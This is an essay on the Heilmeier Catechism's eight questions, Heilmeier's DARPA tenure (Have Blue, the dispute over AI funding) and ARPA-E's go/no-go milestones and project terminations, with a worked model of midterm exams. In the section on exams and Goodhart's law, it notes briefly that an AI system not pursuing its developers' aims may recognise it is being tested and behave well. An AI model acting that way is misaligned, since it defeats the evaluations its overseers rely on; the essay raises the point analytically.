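# The Heilmeier Catechism and the starting and stopping of research programs

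## The eight questions and what each one tests

The Heilmeier Catechism is a list of eight questions that the US defense research agency DARPA asks anyone proposing a research program. They cover the aim, current practice, what is new, why it matters, the risks, the cost, the time, and the tests that will show whether the program worked. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer whose work at the electronics company RCA in the 1960s led to the liquid crystal display, introduced the list while he was DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. The agency still uses it for every proposed program, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, and many other research organizations have adopted it. The questions are much harder to answer in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when nobody can check.

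### Who asks and who answers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was founded in 1958, during the Cold War. It contracts out all its research to companies, universities and other laboratories, and its officials group the contracts into programs. A program is a set of projects with one goal and a fixed end. *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model* (Prabhakar, 2021) puts the usual length at three to five years. Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, wrote it for policymakers who wanted more agencies of this kind. The US already had IARPA, which has served the intelligence agencies since 2006, and ARPA-E, which has worked on energy since 2009. ARPA-H, for health, came later, and Britain has founded its own Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

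Each DARPA program has a program manager who designs it, chooses its projects and can end them. Managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and stay for a few years. Before a program starts, its manager typically spends six to twelve months working out answers to the catechism, and the agency's leaders judge the program by those answers. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, the manager has to convince the director of one of DARPA's technical offices and then the director of the whole agency.

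In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, described this stage as selling the program. Once the leadership approves the program, the manager has a budget, calls for proposals and picks among the teams that respond. A manager therefore answers the questions first and later reads the answers of researchers who want a contract.

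Heilmeier took the answers seriously enough to read every DARPA order, the document the director signs to release money, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he recalled that he commented on each order and that people then began to dig deeper before sending him anything. One visitor objected that his job was to get the money to the universities without asking questions, and Heilmeier also fell out with some of the AI researchers DARPA funded.

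### The list, and what a weak answer gives away

These are the questions in DARPA's current wording.

1. *What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon.* A weak answer names a field or an activity, so there is nothing that anyone could finish. Jargon does similar damage more quietly, because the official who approves the money cannot tell whether she has understood the aim or only the vocabulary.
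2. *How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?* People who answer this badly often don't know their competition. They may be about to repeat existing work, or to beat a method that somebody else will have replaced by the time they finish.
3. *What is new in your approach ...* Proposers like this half of the question and skimp on the other: *... and why do you think it will be successful?* Novelty is cheap, and a weak answer lacks any reason (a recent result, say, or a new instrument) why the thing should work now when earlier attempts failed.
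4. *Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?* If nobody outside the research group would do anything differently after a success, it comes out here.
5. *What are the risks?* "None" means that the goal is timid or that the proposer hasn't looked. A list of generic risks, such as delays and staff turnover, usually means the same.
6. *How much will it cost?* A round total with no parts suggests that the proposer has not worked out the steps, or has started from the available budget and worked backwards.
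7. *How long will it take?* A weak answer here is a date with nothing before it, so that nobody can notice a delay until the end.
8. *What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?* Weak answers offer publications, or a demonstration that the proposer will choose later, or a test that any competent team would pass whether or not its idea was right.

Prabhakar remarks that the questions are easy to ask and surprisingly difficult to answer well. They are difficult partly because they constrain one another. A more ambitious aim makes it easier to explain why the work matters but harder to write the exam that checks for success.

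### Heilmeier's own wording

DARPA's website credits the list to Heilmeier alone, but he recalled that he and his colleagues criticized one another's projects, agreed on a set of questions and made them standard. The version he gave DARPA in 2007 differs from the official one in two important places.

To test importance, Heilmeier had people assume that they were "successful beyond your wildest dreams" and then say what difference it would make to national security. The exaggeration temporarily sets aside the chance of success, so a proposer can't excuse a small payoff by pointing out how achievable it is, and a skeptic can't object to a large one by calling it unlikely. His wording also specified a beneficiary, the military. Today's "Who cares?" leaves the beneficiary open, which suits agencies with other missions but may make the question easier to evade, since a proposer can always find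 someone who cares.

Heilmeier asked what the risks were and whether the proposer had a plan to reduce them. DARPA's current wording includes only the first part, which makes it weaker. An official can read a list of risks once and file it, but a plan links each risk to the work meant to remove it, so someone can check a year later whether it did. Craig Fields, another former director, told DARPA that nobody seeks high risk; people seek high payoff, and the risk comes with it. If he is right, a proposer earns credit for the payoff and for knowing how to reduce the risk, but not for the risk itself.

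Heilmeier grouped cost, time and exams as the "blocking-and-tackling" questions, after the unglamorous basics of American football. The label makes the exams sound routine, though much depends on them later.

Other versions have circulated, not always with eight questions. In *Heilmeier's Catechism*, a text from his years as chief executive of the telephone research company Bellcore, Heilmeier put cost and time on one line and extended the risk question to "the risks and the payoffs". Cheung and Howell (2017), in *George H. Heilmeier*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, listed nine questions, separating "Who cares?" from the difference that success would make. IndustryWeek's *1993 Tech Leader* (1993) also printed nine, but its extra question was a commercial one, "How do our customers get paid?" Agencies have since added questions about misuse and about who gets access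 to the results.

In the same magazine profile, Heilmeier answers some of his own questions about a national information network. He had an aim (access to information anywhere, at any time, in any medium), an account of current practice (people go to the information when it could come to them) and a reason to expect success (microelectronics and fiber optics were making computing and transmission nearly free). He thought the main risk was regulation, because he saw no need for major new inventions. He also gave a rough timeline, predicting that fiber would not reach every American home until well into the second decade of the twenty-first century. The article includes no cost and no exam. A magazine interview doesn't require a full proposal, but these are the questions that usually go unanswered.

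### Questions for starting and questions for stopping

The decision to start a program depends mostly on the answers about its aim and importance. A good budget doesn't make up for an unclear aim or for a goal that would change little if achieved. The same two answers seldom give grounds for stopping later, because a program's results hardly affect them. Even if a team misses every target, its goal will matter as much as it did at the start.

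The remaining answers contain claims that can turn out false while the work is under way. Elliott's experience shows this for the question about current practice. Over four years he spent roughly $10 million to $12 million of one program's money on older methods for extracting cause and effect from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of what his contractors had built with a language model that had some extra training. It did as well on the first pass, and in some cases much better. He thinks the original premise was reasonable when he pitched it, but circumstances changed. Asking about current practice again in the fourth year would have given a reason to end that line of work, but not the program, whose aim was unaffected.

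Wrong answers about cost and time are easier to spot, because the program overspends or runs late. An answer about risk can also be shown wrong, but only if someone wrote a plan with dates in it. The midterm and final exams, both tests named in advance, give the most direct evidence. The midterm result decides whether a program continues, and the final exam shows whether it reached its goal.

DARPA's version of the catechism requires exams "to check for success" but doesn't specify what happens to a program that fails one. It therefore has no stopping rule, meaning a condition, set before work begins, for ending it. A proposer can answer all eight questions well without committing anyone to stop after a bad result.

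In practice, people use their judgment to decide whether work continues. Prabhakar describes program managers speeding up lines of work that show promise and redirecting or stopping those that yield nothing. Cheney and Van Atta report that writers on DARPA regularly mention its willingness to terminate projects that don't perform. These are mostly projects within a program, though. Ending a whole program is harder, because the manager who would have to recommend it also thought of the program and spent up to a year selling it. Elliott briefed the leaders of his office or the agency on each program about once a year. This provides some check, but its strength must depend a good deal on whether anyone wrote down a pass mark at the start.

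Heilmeier did not think of the questions mainly as a filter. When asked how many projects survived them, he said he didn't really remember, and that a better question was how many had changed.

### What a midterm exam is worth

To illustrate the value of an exam, suppose a program costs $50 million over its life and has a 10% chance of success. An agency that funds many such programs to the end pays an average of $500 million for each success.

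Suppose the agency adds a midterm exam after the first $15 million, and 90% of the programs that would eventually succeed pass it, along with 30% of those that would eventually fail. Then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% of all programs pass. The agency spends $15 million on every program and the remaining $35 million on 36% of them, an average of $27.6 million per program. It also cancels one in ten of the programs that would have succeeded, so the chance of success drops to 9%. Each success now costs about $307 million.

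Suppose instead that the exam doesn't predict success and both groups pass 60% of the time. Average spending is then $36 million, the chance of success is 6%, and each success costs $600 million. The agency would have done better without the exam.

| Invented exam at $15 million | Average spending | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exam | $50.0 million | 10% | $500 million |
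| 90% of successes and 30% of failures pass | $27.6 million | 9% | $307 million |
| 60% of both pass | $36.0 million | 6% | $600 million |
| 90% of both pass | $46.5 million | 9% | $517 million |

In general, let C be the full cost of the program, c the spending up to the exam, p the chance of success without an exam, s the share of eventual successes that pass, and f the share of eventual failures that pass. The overall pass rate is q = ps + (1 − p)f, and

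cost per success = [c + q(C − c)] / (ps).

Without an exam it is C/p. With a little rearranging, the exam lowers the cost per success exactly when

(1 − p)(s − f) > (c/C)(1 − q).

The right-hand side is never negative, so an exam can lower the cost per success only if s is greater than f, that is, if good programs pass more often than bad ones. The gap must also be large enough to make up for the money already spent by exam day, so an early, crude exam can save more than a late, sharper one. With the same $50 million program, an exam after $5 million that 90% of successes and 50% of failures pass lowers the cost per success to about $326 million. An exam after $35 million with pass rates of 95% and 10% lowers it only to about $398 million.

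The model is also crude. It treats a failed program as worthless, whereas Elliott says that very few programs fail completely and that many advance their fields without reaching the stated goal. It assumes that the agency has other 10% ideas to fund with the money it saves. It also leaves out programs that change course after a bad result, which was the effect Heilmeier cared about. Its most problematic assumption is probably that anyone knows s and f. An agency with a long record of similar programs might estimate them, but for a new kind of research they are guesses.

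Most exams measure a proxy for the thing one cares about. One of Elliott's programs aimed at AI that could understand how a small team of people works together and coach it. He assigned one group of contractors to build a test bed in a virtual game and run the evaluations there, while others developed the AI agents. Coaching that works in the game is a proxy for coaching that works on a real mission, and how good a proxy it is remains a separate empirical question.

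Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once someone rewards people or systems for raising it. If continued funding depends on the game, teams will get better at the game, including those whose ideas would never work outside it. In the invented example, the failures' pass rate would gradually rise from 30%. At about 85% the exam would no longer be worth its cost, and at 90%, the last row of the table, it would be worse than having no exam, even though the exam itself had not changed and good programs still passed as often.

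In AI alignment, the two pass rates can also become equal because the AI system itself takes the exam. A system that pursues its developers' aims will behave well when tested, but so may a system that doesn't pursue them and can recognize that it is being tested.

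## DARPA under Heilmeier, 1975–1977: stealth aircraft and artificial intelligence

About two weeks after becoming director, Heilmeier decided that taking the job was a mistake. He came from the Pentagon office that supervised defense research, where he had covered electronics and computers and helped start a monthly meeting of the armed services that reduced duplicated work. In his interview for DARPA, he recalled that the agency had good people for building large systems, but that much of its science needed a closer look than the agency was then able to give it. The Catechism came out of his attempts to provide that scrutiny. Over the next three years, he put the same kind of question to the designers of a stealth aircraft and to university researchers in AI, with very different results.

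### How the questions arose

Some of DARPA's office directors told Heilmeier to talk to them and not to their staff. He refused, and regularly walked around the building to ask people about their work in their offices. When he commented on a funding order and its author replied that he didn't understand the work, Heilmeier said he would be right down to talk about it.

The fixed list that Heilmeier and his staff agreed on let people prepare for the questions in advance, which they could not do with a director's comments. Someone who knew that an order would come back with a question about current practice could look into it before sending the order. Every proposal also faced the same questions, whether the proposer wanted to build an airplane or to find out how a computer might understand English.

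### Six silver bullets

About four months into the job, Heilmeier spent an afternoon alone with James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, going through six projects that he called silver bullets. When Schlesinger asked what the phrase meant, Heilmeier gave a definition that set a threshold for the catechism's question about importance. A silver bullet had to offer a capability the military didn't have, about ten times the performance for the same price, or the same capability for less money.

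In 2007 Heilmeier described five of the six projects. One was an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Another was to make the oceans "transparent", so that the Navy could find quiet submarines at long range. DARPA also wanted high-energy lasers in space, mainly to defend against ballistic missiles, and command-and-control systems that would adapt to the commander. The fifth project was to predict when armored vehicles would break down.

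The sixth was probably software. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist then running DARPA's computing office, counted an all-out attack on the Defense Department's software problems among the silver bullets in his *Easter Message* (1975), a long note he sent to the heads of the main AI laboratories that April.

The submarine work shows the kind of project Heilmeier liked. Members of JASON, a group of university scientists who advised DARPA, had recognized that sound in the ocean kept its pattern over much longer distances than anyone had thought. If they were right, two distant arrays of underwater sensors should pick up matching signals from the same submarine. DARPA brought the signals from two arrays to one place on the West Coast and compared them to locate the submarine. Before that, the Navy could tell only that a submarine was somewhere in the northern Pacific.

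Schlesinger liked all six. Afterwards he would call Heilmeier to ask how the invisible airplane was going, when he would get it, and how Heilmeier would make it work. These were similar to the questions Heilmeier himself asked.

### Have Blue

The military had an obvious use for stealth aircraft. Israel had lost many planes to surface-to-air missiles in the 1973 war, and jamming the missiles' radar worked only some of the time.

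Aircraft designers normally begin with aerodynamic performance. Heilmeier told Secretary of Defense Schlesinger that DARPA would instead start by minimizing the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears to radar, and accept whatever aerodynamic performance was left. This approach assumed that survival depended more on avoiding radar detection than on flying well. The idea was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and Heilmeier called it a fundamental principle.

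The main engineering risk was that a shape chosen to evade radar made the aircraft unstable, so it needed a flight control system that corrected it continuously. DARPA took one from the F-16, a fighter aircraft. Heilmeier said other organizations might have designed a new one, but he had promised to get the airplane into the air in two years, which left no time to invent anything that already existed. Borrowing parts probably also meant that a failure would have been fairly easy to interpret, since most of the novelty was in the shape.

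The Air Force stood to gain most from a stealth aircraft, but it was dead set against DARPA building an airplane. DARPA replied that it wanted only to demonstrate a principle, and the Air Force still refused to help. Heilmeier went to its chief of staff, General David Jones, and found the general who had turned him down sitting in the office. Jones heard the briefing and told the other general to help, and after that DARPA got everything it needed from the Air Force. If the program had depended on the customer's answer to "Who cares?", it would have ended before Heilmeier went to Jones.

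Heilmeier watched from the end of the runway early one morning as the aircraft, code-named Have Blue, took off. He kept a few pink stones he picked up there, and he rated that morning above anything he had done with liquid crystals.

The first flight was a good exam because Heilmeier had named it in advance, with a deadline, and the team couldn't reinterpret the result afterwards. But it tested only half of the claim. It showed that an aircraft designed to evade radar could still fly, which the design had put in doubt. Finding out whether radar could detect the aircraft required a separate radar test. Both kinds of test already existed, and both came close to measuring what the military wanted to know. A test range is a proxy for war, but a much better one than most research programs have.

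### How the AI researchers got their money

DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, started under Licklider in 1962, and he returned for a second term shortly before Heilmeier arrived. By his estimate, DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in a little over ten years, much of it at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

Heilmeier thought that some of this research was fine and that some of it would take a very long time. He complained that the researchers wrote no reports from which he could judge progress and sent in no interesting proposals, but still expected to get the money.

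The researchers' recollections support him on this. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum, who built some of the first programs to reason like human experts at Stanford, described the early proposals as "little more than a handshake", short statements of what his group thought was important to do and roughly how. If he decided halfway through a year that machine learning had become the hottest problem, the office accepted the change without questions. Licklider had tried to get more detail in writing. He said in Aspray and Norberg (1988), *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that in his first term he had practically written some proposals himself because he couldn't convince the researchers that they had to have milestones.

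The AI proposals were bad answers to Heilmeier's questions, particularly those about the aim and the exams. There was a reason for this besides laziness. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell, who had helped found AI and led much of the work at Carnegie Mellon, said that the computing office had aimed to create and nurture a scientific field. Other DARPA offices, as he saw it, ran technology projects for about five years and then moved the money to something else. He also thought the computing office could work as it did because its directors were scientists as good as the ones they funded, so directors and researchers could trust each other's taste.

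This arrangement suited the people involved. Feigenbaum also had support from the National Institutes of Health, which sent his applications to other scientists for review, and each renewal took him about half a year. His DARPA renewals were generally routine. His annual DARPA funding grew from about $200,000 to $800,000 over several years, when a typical National Science Foundation grant was $25,000 to $35,000. One of the increases came after Licklider told him to double his request.

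The weakness of this arrangement is that outsiders cannot check it. A director who did not share the researchers' taste, and had to justify the budget to Congress, had no basis for judging the work. An earlier director, Steve Lukasik, had noticed the problem before Heilmeier. Around 1970 he asked what AI had done for him lately, and the researchers assembled a thick document in reply. By Feigenbaum's account, Lukasik was persuaded by Dendral, a program that interpreted chemists' mass-spectrometer data at a level that otherwise took a PhD.

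### What the researchers feared

Licklider wrote his *Easter Message* over several days in late March and early April 1975, adding to it after each conversation with Heilmeier. He credited Heilmeier with being bright, energetic and generous with his time, but thought the two of them started from different assumptions. Licklider took it as an axiom that getting computers to understand language would have profound consequences for the military. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed it and would put up some money now.

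He feared that DARPA would end up supporting only research on specific military problems, with a military "buyer" waiting to take over each idea as soon as it took shape. He pointed to advances that had already had major effects, including the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet), the programming language LISP, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He argued that an agency can't produce advances this large by making many small improvements and handing each one straight to the armed services.

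The ARPANET is a good argument for basic research in general, but a weaker one for any particular proposal, since a proposer with a bad idea can cite it too. Licklider also admitted that the argument was not persuading people. He wrote that when asked what national defense had got for its $50 million, most people answered that they didn't know, or "nothing". His office could reply that AI had contributed much of time-sharing and that a few programs now performed at the level of human experts, but the administrators who asked had intelligent weapons in mind.

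Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected to milestones themselves. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes him as saying "there's no way to schedule discoveries". This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the question about how long the work will take. It is less of a problem for the exams, because a team that can't promise a discovery by March can still say what it will have tried by then and which results would make it give up the approach.

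Newell remembered a meeting in Washington at which Heilmeier lectured the researchers for several hours on how things were going to be. He "totally cowed" them, and nobody answered back. Arthur Norberg, the historian who interviewed Newell, had heard from others that people challenged Heilmeier at a meeting in a hotel near Dulles airport, but Newell didn't remember that meeting. Newell also recalled that Heilmeier first announced that DARPA would stop funding university research and leave it to the National Science Foundation. When Norberg pressed him, Newell said he had never seen this in writing.

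According to Licklider's note, a milder account than Newell's and written at the time, DARPA wanted the foundation or some other agency to take over the support of basic AI research, or at least to carry a fairer share of it. This is probably closer to what Heilmeier ordered, though Newell's account is better evidence of how it felt.

### The bargain

By the Tuesday after Easter, the instructions were specific. DARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research and redirect most of the work to testing what the field could already do for the Defense Department. The total AI budget would stay level but would now have to cover applications as well. Some contracts would get extensions of about six months while their holders changed direction. Licklider's office could decide how to divide the money, though he expected Heilmeier to do it for him if the shift went too slowly.

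He also listed what Heilmeier wanted from the computing office:

- computers that could read Morse code through noise and other signals
- detection of key words in a stream of speech
- systems that understood speech, if the military had a clear use for them
- a solution to the department's software problem
- a real contribution to command and control
- help with sonar

Of these aims, "solve the software problem" would not answer Heilmeier's own first question. The Morse and sonar aims are much better because people already did both jobs, and their performance gave the researchers a standard to aim for. Skilled Navy operators could look at the wiggly lines a recorder drew from underwater sound and pick out the one that was probably the target. DARPA wanted a program that did the same, and Feigenbaum's group took on the problem in a project called HASP. Heilmeier remembered the Morse code task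 as identifying the sender from the way he tapped the key, which is harder than the task in Licklider's list.

He thought both groups had been "reasonably successful". He gave no figures, and he had a stake in that judgment because these were the results he could show to Congress.

In return for the researchers' work on near-term problems that Heilmeier thought important, DARPA kept paying for basic research. Heilmeier said that each side had given a little. He admitted that he didn't understand some of the basic research, and brought in people who could evaluate it.

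Licklider proposed something similar in the same note, although he had begun it as a warning. He wrote that his office should take on applications and bring in companies and military laboratories as an engineering arm for the universities. The budget might stay level or fall until it was clear that the new approach worked. He also conceded that basic AI research was probably "playing so much to itself" that it was doing itself harm.

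What the researchers lost is less clear. Feigenbaum remembered the period as rough, but with small budget cuts or none. He misremembered some details (he put Heilmeier's term at 1973 to 1975), and as leader of the sonar work he was among those least likely to be hurt by cuts. The Charles Babbage Institute's summary of the Newell interview refers to Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, especially speech recognition. Newell said that Heilmeier was "not implacably hostile" and that things went up and down over his years as director. If the total budget stayed level and part of it now went to applications, funding for basic research must have shrunk, and high inflation would have reduced its value further, though nobody seems to have recorded by how much.

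Licklider left later in 1975. Newell said Heilmeier forced him out, and Norberg also described him as pushed out. But Licklider's note shows that he had been planning to return to MIT that September anyway. He worried that Heilmeier would use the vacancy to appoint someone interested only in applications. Heilmeier chose David Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics, without consulting the researchers as a group. Newell thought Russell turned out to be pretty reasonable.

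Some projects lost little under the new direction. Licklider pointed out in 1988 that a program able to act as a Morse operator interests academics because it has to plan as a person does, and interests the military because it works. In speech research, however, an intelligence officer wanted to pick a few critical words out of a conversation, while the scientists wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech. A program could become very good at the officer's task without getting much closer to the scientists' goal. Heilmeier's aim was easier to test, but a group that adopted it would have been working on a different problem.

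By Heilmeier's preferred measure, the number of projects that his questions changed, AI may have been the largest case of all.

### Better proposals or different research?

Heilmeier gave both explanations in a 2007 interview. He blamed the dispute on the missing reports and proposals. When asked about regrets, he said that computer science in general had a "longer cycle time". It still needed new inventions, whereas stealth had started from a principle and needed few new parts.

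The second explanation holds up better, and the best evidence is adaptive command and control, one of the silver bullets on Heilmeier's own list. It had a clear aim, to let a commander ask a question and get a quick answer. The limits of current practice were also clear, since an answer could take a week at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters. Yet the project did not deliver while Heilmeier was there, and he later said that at the time they "didn't have the foggiest idea" how to produce it. The proposal can hardly have been the problem, since Heilmeier was promoting the idea himself and the Secretary had approved it. The necessary databases and search methods didn't exist yet.

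The laser research supports the same conclusion. Thirty years later, Heilmeier still could not say whether lasers would ever play a part in missile defense. The AI researchers made reasonable progress on sonar and Morse code once someone gave them narrow problems that people could already solve, though their habits had not changed and their paperwork was presumably still weak.

Better proposals would still have spared the researchers some of the hostility, and they might have exposed groups that had no idea where they were going, which Licklider's system could easily have hidden. But even with better proposals, language understanding would have taken more than two years. An exam at that point would mostly have shown that neither the good approaches nor the hopeless ones had produced a system that understood language.

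Heilmeier was not consistent about how long he was willing to wait. He said that what mattered about AI was what DARPA could do with it now, not in 20 years. But when he discussed command and control, he noted with satisfaction that search engines had arrived 20 years later and did what he had wanted. That standard would also justify much of the basic AI research he doubted, and he said himself that expert systems had become so ordinary that people took them for granted.

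This account rests on a handful of cases and mostly on memories recorded up to three decades later. The main exception is Licklider's note. Stealth was an unusually clear-cut example, and the one Heilmeier most enjoyed remembering. Some of DARPA's other hardware was less successful. A light armored vehicle from the same years carried a rapid-fire gun that proved too small to destroy some of the Soviet tanks it was supposed to fight.

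The basic research had no exam of its own. Under the bargain, DARPA justified it partly by the results of the applied projects funded alongside it, which an outsider could check. But that made sonar a proxy for the whole field. Success with sonar was good evidence that AI could already help the Navy, though much weaker evidence about the rest of the research, including the parts that Heilmeier did not understand.

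## ARPA-E: numerical targets and the ending of energy projects

Heilmeier's sonar exam covered only a small part of the AI research that DARPA was funding. Energy research comes closer to having exams for a whole program, because much of what people want from a better battery or solar panel is a lower price. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has built its practice around numerical targets of this kind. Congress created it within the Department of Energy in 2007, modeled it on DARPA, and first funded it in 2009. By the mid-2010s it received around $280 million a year, about a tenth of DARPA's budget. It is still looking for new work. *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* is a call for proposals, and the *Program Director Networking Event* at the agency's April 2026 summit offered people with a big idea ten minutes with a program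 manager.

### The questions under another name

ARPA-E uses a version of the catechism that it calls "Program Framing Questions". Slides from about 2016 by Rohlfing, an ARPA-E official, list the questions and label them "Adapted from the DARPA Heilmeier questions". The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an outside evaluation by a committee of experts, reports that a program director, ARPA-E's term for a program manager, must answer a set of questions satisfactorily before a program can go forward. The committee also found that researchers who apply for funding are "effectively" answering the catechism.

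Managers usually arrive with an idea they pitched in their job interview. They read the literature, visit laboratories and then hold a workshop, where outside experts help set targets that the field considers aggressive but reachable. The other managers then challenge the proposal. Former managers told the committee that the worst response to a first pitch was no challenge. If the agency's director approves the program, ARPA-E publishes the targets in a call for proposals, before any team has results to defend.

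A 2014 ARPA-E call for solar arrays, under a program called MOSAIC, shows what these numerical targets look like. In one category, an array had to convert more than 30% of sunlight into electricity, cost less than $125 per square meter to produce, stand less than 2.5 centimeters high and have a projected loss of performance below 1% a year. Each limit ruled out an easy way of meeting the others, so a team could not, for example, reach the efficiency target with an array that cost too much to produce.

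ARPA-E's short version of the catechism's question about importance is "If it Works will it Matter?", which appears on a slide by Cheeseman (2022), who manages one of the agency's battery programs. In an earlier battery program, the answer was mostly arithmetic.

### The BEEST targets

In 2010 ARPA-E began Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation (BEEST). According to ARPA-E's *BEEST*, its ten projects were to develop rechargeable batteries that would let electric cars meet or beat gasoline cars on price and performance. The National Academies put the program's funding at $32.4 million, while ARPA-E's 2011 slides list $52.8 million over three years. The two figures may count different things.

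In those slides, ARPA-E compared its main targets with the batteries of the time. All the figures are for a complete battery system, not just the cells.

| Measure | Batteries in 2011 | BEEST target |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh) stored | $750 | under $250 |
| Energy per kilogram | 100 watt-hours | 200 watt-hours or more |
| Energy per liter | 200 watt-hours | 300 watt-hours or more |

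ARPA-E assumed that a car travels four miles on a kilowatt-hour, and its figures imply a battery weighing about 300 kilograms. That battery would hold 30 kWh at 100 watt-hours per kilogram, enough for 120 miles, and 60 kWh at the target density, enough for 240 miles. The 60 kWh battery would have cost $45,000 at the 2011 price, more than many cars, and would cost $15,000 at the target price.

Electronic Design's *Research Sponsored by ARPA-E Seeks Next Generation EV Power Technology* points out that the price of gasoline cars shows no clear relation to their range, because a larger fuel tank adds little cost or weight. Drivers who want more range from an electric car have to buy a larger battery. In ARPA-E's table of driving costs, increasing the range from 50 to 350 miles raises the cost per mile by about 80% if the battery costs $300 per kWh, but by a little under half if it costs $150.

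A single battery had to meet the targets together. A cell that stored twice the energy at five times the price would have made a good paper but been too expensive for a car. Secondary targets covered other possible failures. One required power of 400 watts per kilogram for 30 seconds with the battery 80% empty, to rule out batteries too weak to accelerate the car.

Batteries did become much cheaper. Cheeseman's 2022 slides assume $150 per kWh, and her *EVs4ALL Program Update* (2025) gives the state of the art as $120 and her program's target as under $75. These later figures may be for cells alone, which would exaggerate the fall in cost since 2011, but the difference is large enough that costs have very probably fallen below the BEEST target.

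This is much weaker evidence about BEEST itself, because prices fell worldwide, including at manufacturers that ARPA-E never funded. In 2022 Cheeseman counted 28 active companies whose battery projects the agency had supported through BEEST and other programs. A company's survival shows that it found other money, but not that its battery met the targets or is on sale.

The fall in prices also shows a weakness in fixed targets. A team that met the program's target of $250 per kWh today could not compete, because existing products are now much cheaper. Elliott had the same problem at DARPA when language models overtook his contractors' methods.

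### From a missed milestone to a termination

The law that created ARPA-E makes the agency's director responsible for ending programs that are not achieving their goals, while DARPA's version of the catechism does not address ending programs. Under the accompanying congressional report, the director was expected to set milestones and to quickly end or restructure projects that missed them.

After ARPA-E selects a team, the two sides negotiate milestones for about 90 days before any money arrives. They start with the result the team hopes to deliver and work backwards to what it must show along the way, and by when. The most important are go/no-go milestones, which a project either meets or misses. These usually begin early in the second year. Teams tend to propose milestones they think they can reach. The agency pushes for harder ones, "to the edge, but not over", and wants each to be specific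 and quantifiable.

The contract gives ARPA-E the right to step in at any time. After a go/no-go review, the agency can let the project continue, redirect it, put it on hold until more data arrive, or suspend or end it. ARPA-E also sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, because Congress might cut the agency's budget to nothing in any year. Projects therefore stop early because someone decides to stop them, not because Congress has cut the budget.

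Every quarter the team reports its progress and meets the manager, who rates the project overall and on technical progress, cost and schedule. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

When a team misses a milestone, the manager and the team first try to work out why. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower, postpone or drop it. If a team meets its milestones easily, the manager may make the later ones harder. In difficult cases they may talk every week. The agency is willing to renegotiate "if there is still a clear path to the final objective", a sensible condition because it lets the route change but not the goal. But the manager who judges whether the path is still clear may well have chosen the project.

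A go/no-go milestone is therefore close to a stopping rule. The two sides write down the condition before work begins, but the contract allows ARPA-E to end the project without requiring it to. The National Academies defended this discretion. If two red quarters in a row automatically ended a project, they argued, ARPA-E might have to stop good work because its lead scientist had been ill for a few months. They also cited research by Manso, who found that strict termination suits incremental improvement, while the search for new technologies needs patience with early failure.

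The manager also has to think about the program as a whole. In *HITEMMP Annual Technical Review*, a set of slides for one program's annual review, Kizilyalli (2022) described the initial projects as "shots on goal" and listed "Portfolio Rebalancing" as a later stage in a program's life. On this view, ending a project is easier to accept because the manager expected from the start that some projects would fail.

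### What the project records show

ARPA-E gave the Academies' consultants its internal records, with the project names removed. Managers had rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again in the next quarter, a 29% chance of moving up to yellow and a 5% chance of moving up to green. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share of projects with changed milestones must be higher, because the database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date.

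ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. Elsewhere the report gives a total of only 234 completed projects, so the 440 probably include some that were still running, and the rate among finished projects may have been closer to 11%. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end.

These numbers are low for an agency that exists to take risks. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so most of those that got into serious trouble carried on. If the terminated projects stopped halfway on average, ending them saved only 3% to 5% of the money. The average project's budget grew by about $200,000 and its schedule by half a year. The records don't show whether most projects were healthy, the managers were lenient, or the milestones were easier than the agency intended.

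The quarterly reviews probably did more by changing projects than by ending them. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) supports this reading. It treats the managers' powers as real options, a finance term for the right, but not the obligation, to change an investment later. Managers could abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or schedule. Like a good midterm exam, the option to abandon a project can reduce the cost of a risky start.

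Goldstein and Kearney found that managers often changed projects, especially their schedules, and that the changes responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that managers had cut back were less likely to produce short-term research outputs, such as papers and patents, than other projects that ended up at a similar size. They concluded that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research money more productive.

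The lower output of the projects that were cut has at least two explanations. Managers may have recognized weak projects and cut them, in which case the result confirms their judgment. The cut itself may also have reduced output, if a team that loses its last year loses the time to write up its results. Probably both happened. Separating the two effects would require knowing what the same projects would have produced with their full budgets.

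Goldstein and Kearney were also the Academies' consultants, so the same people did both analyses of the agency's records. The 2017 dataset contained the quarterly reports and results of the 234 projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

A project may go from yellow to green because the team caught up or because the manager lowered the target. The consultants found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated but could not determine which caused the other. ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed. Goodhart's law applies in a mild form, since a green rating makes both the team and the manager look better, and together they can change the milestones.

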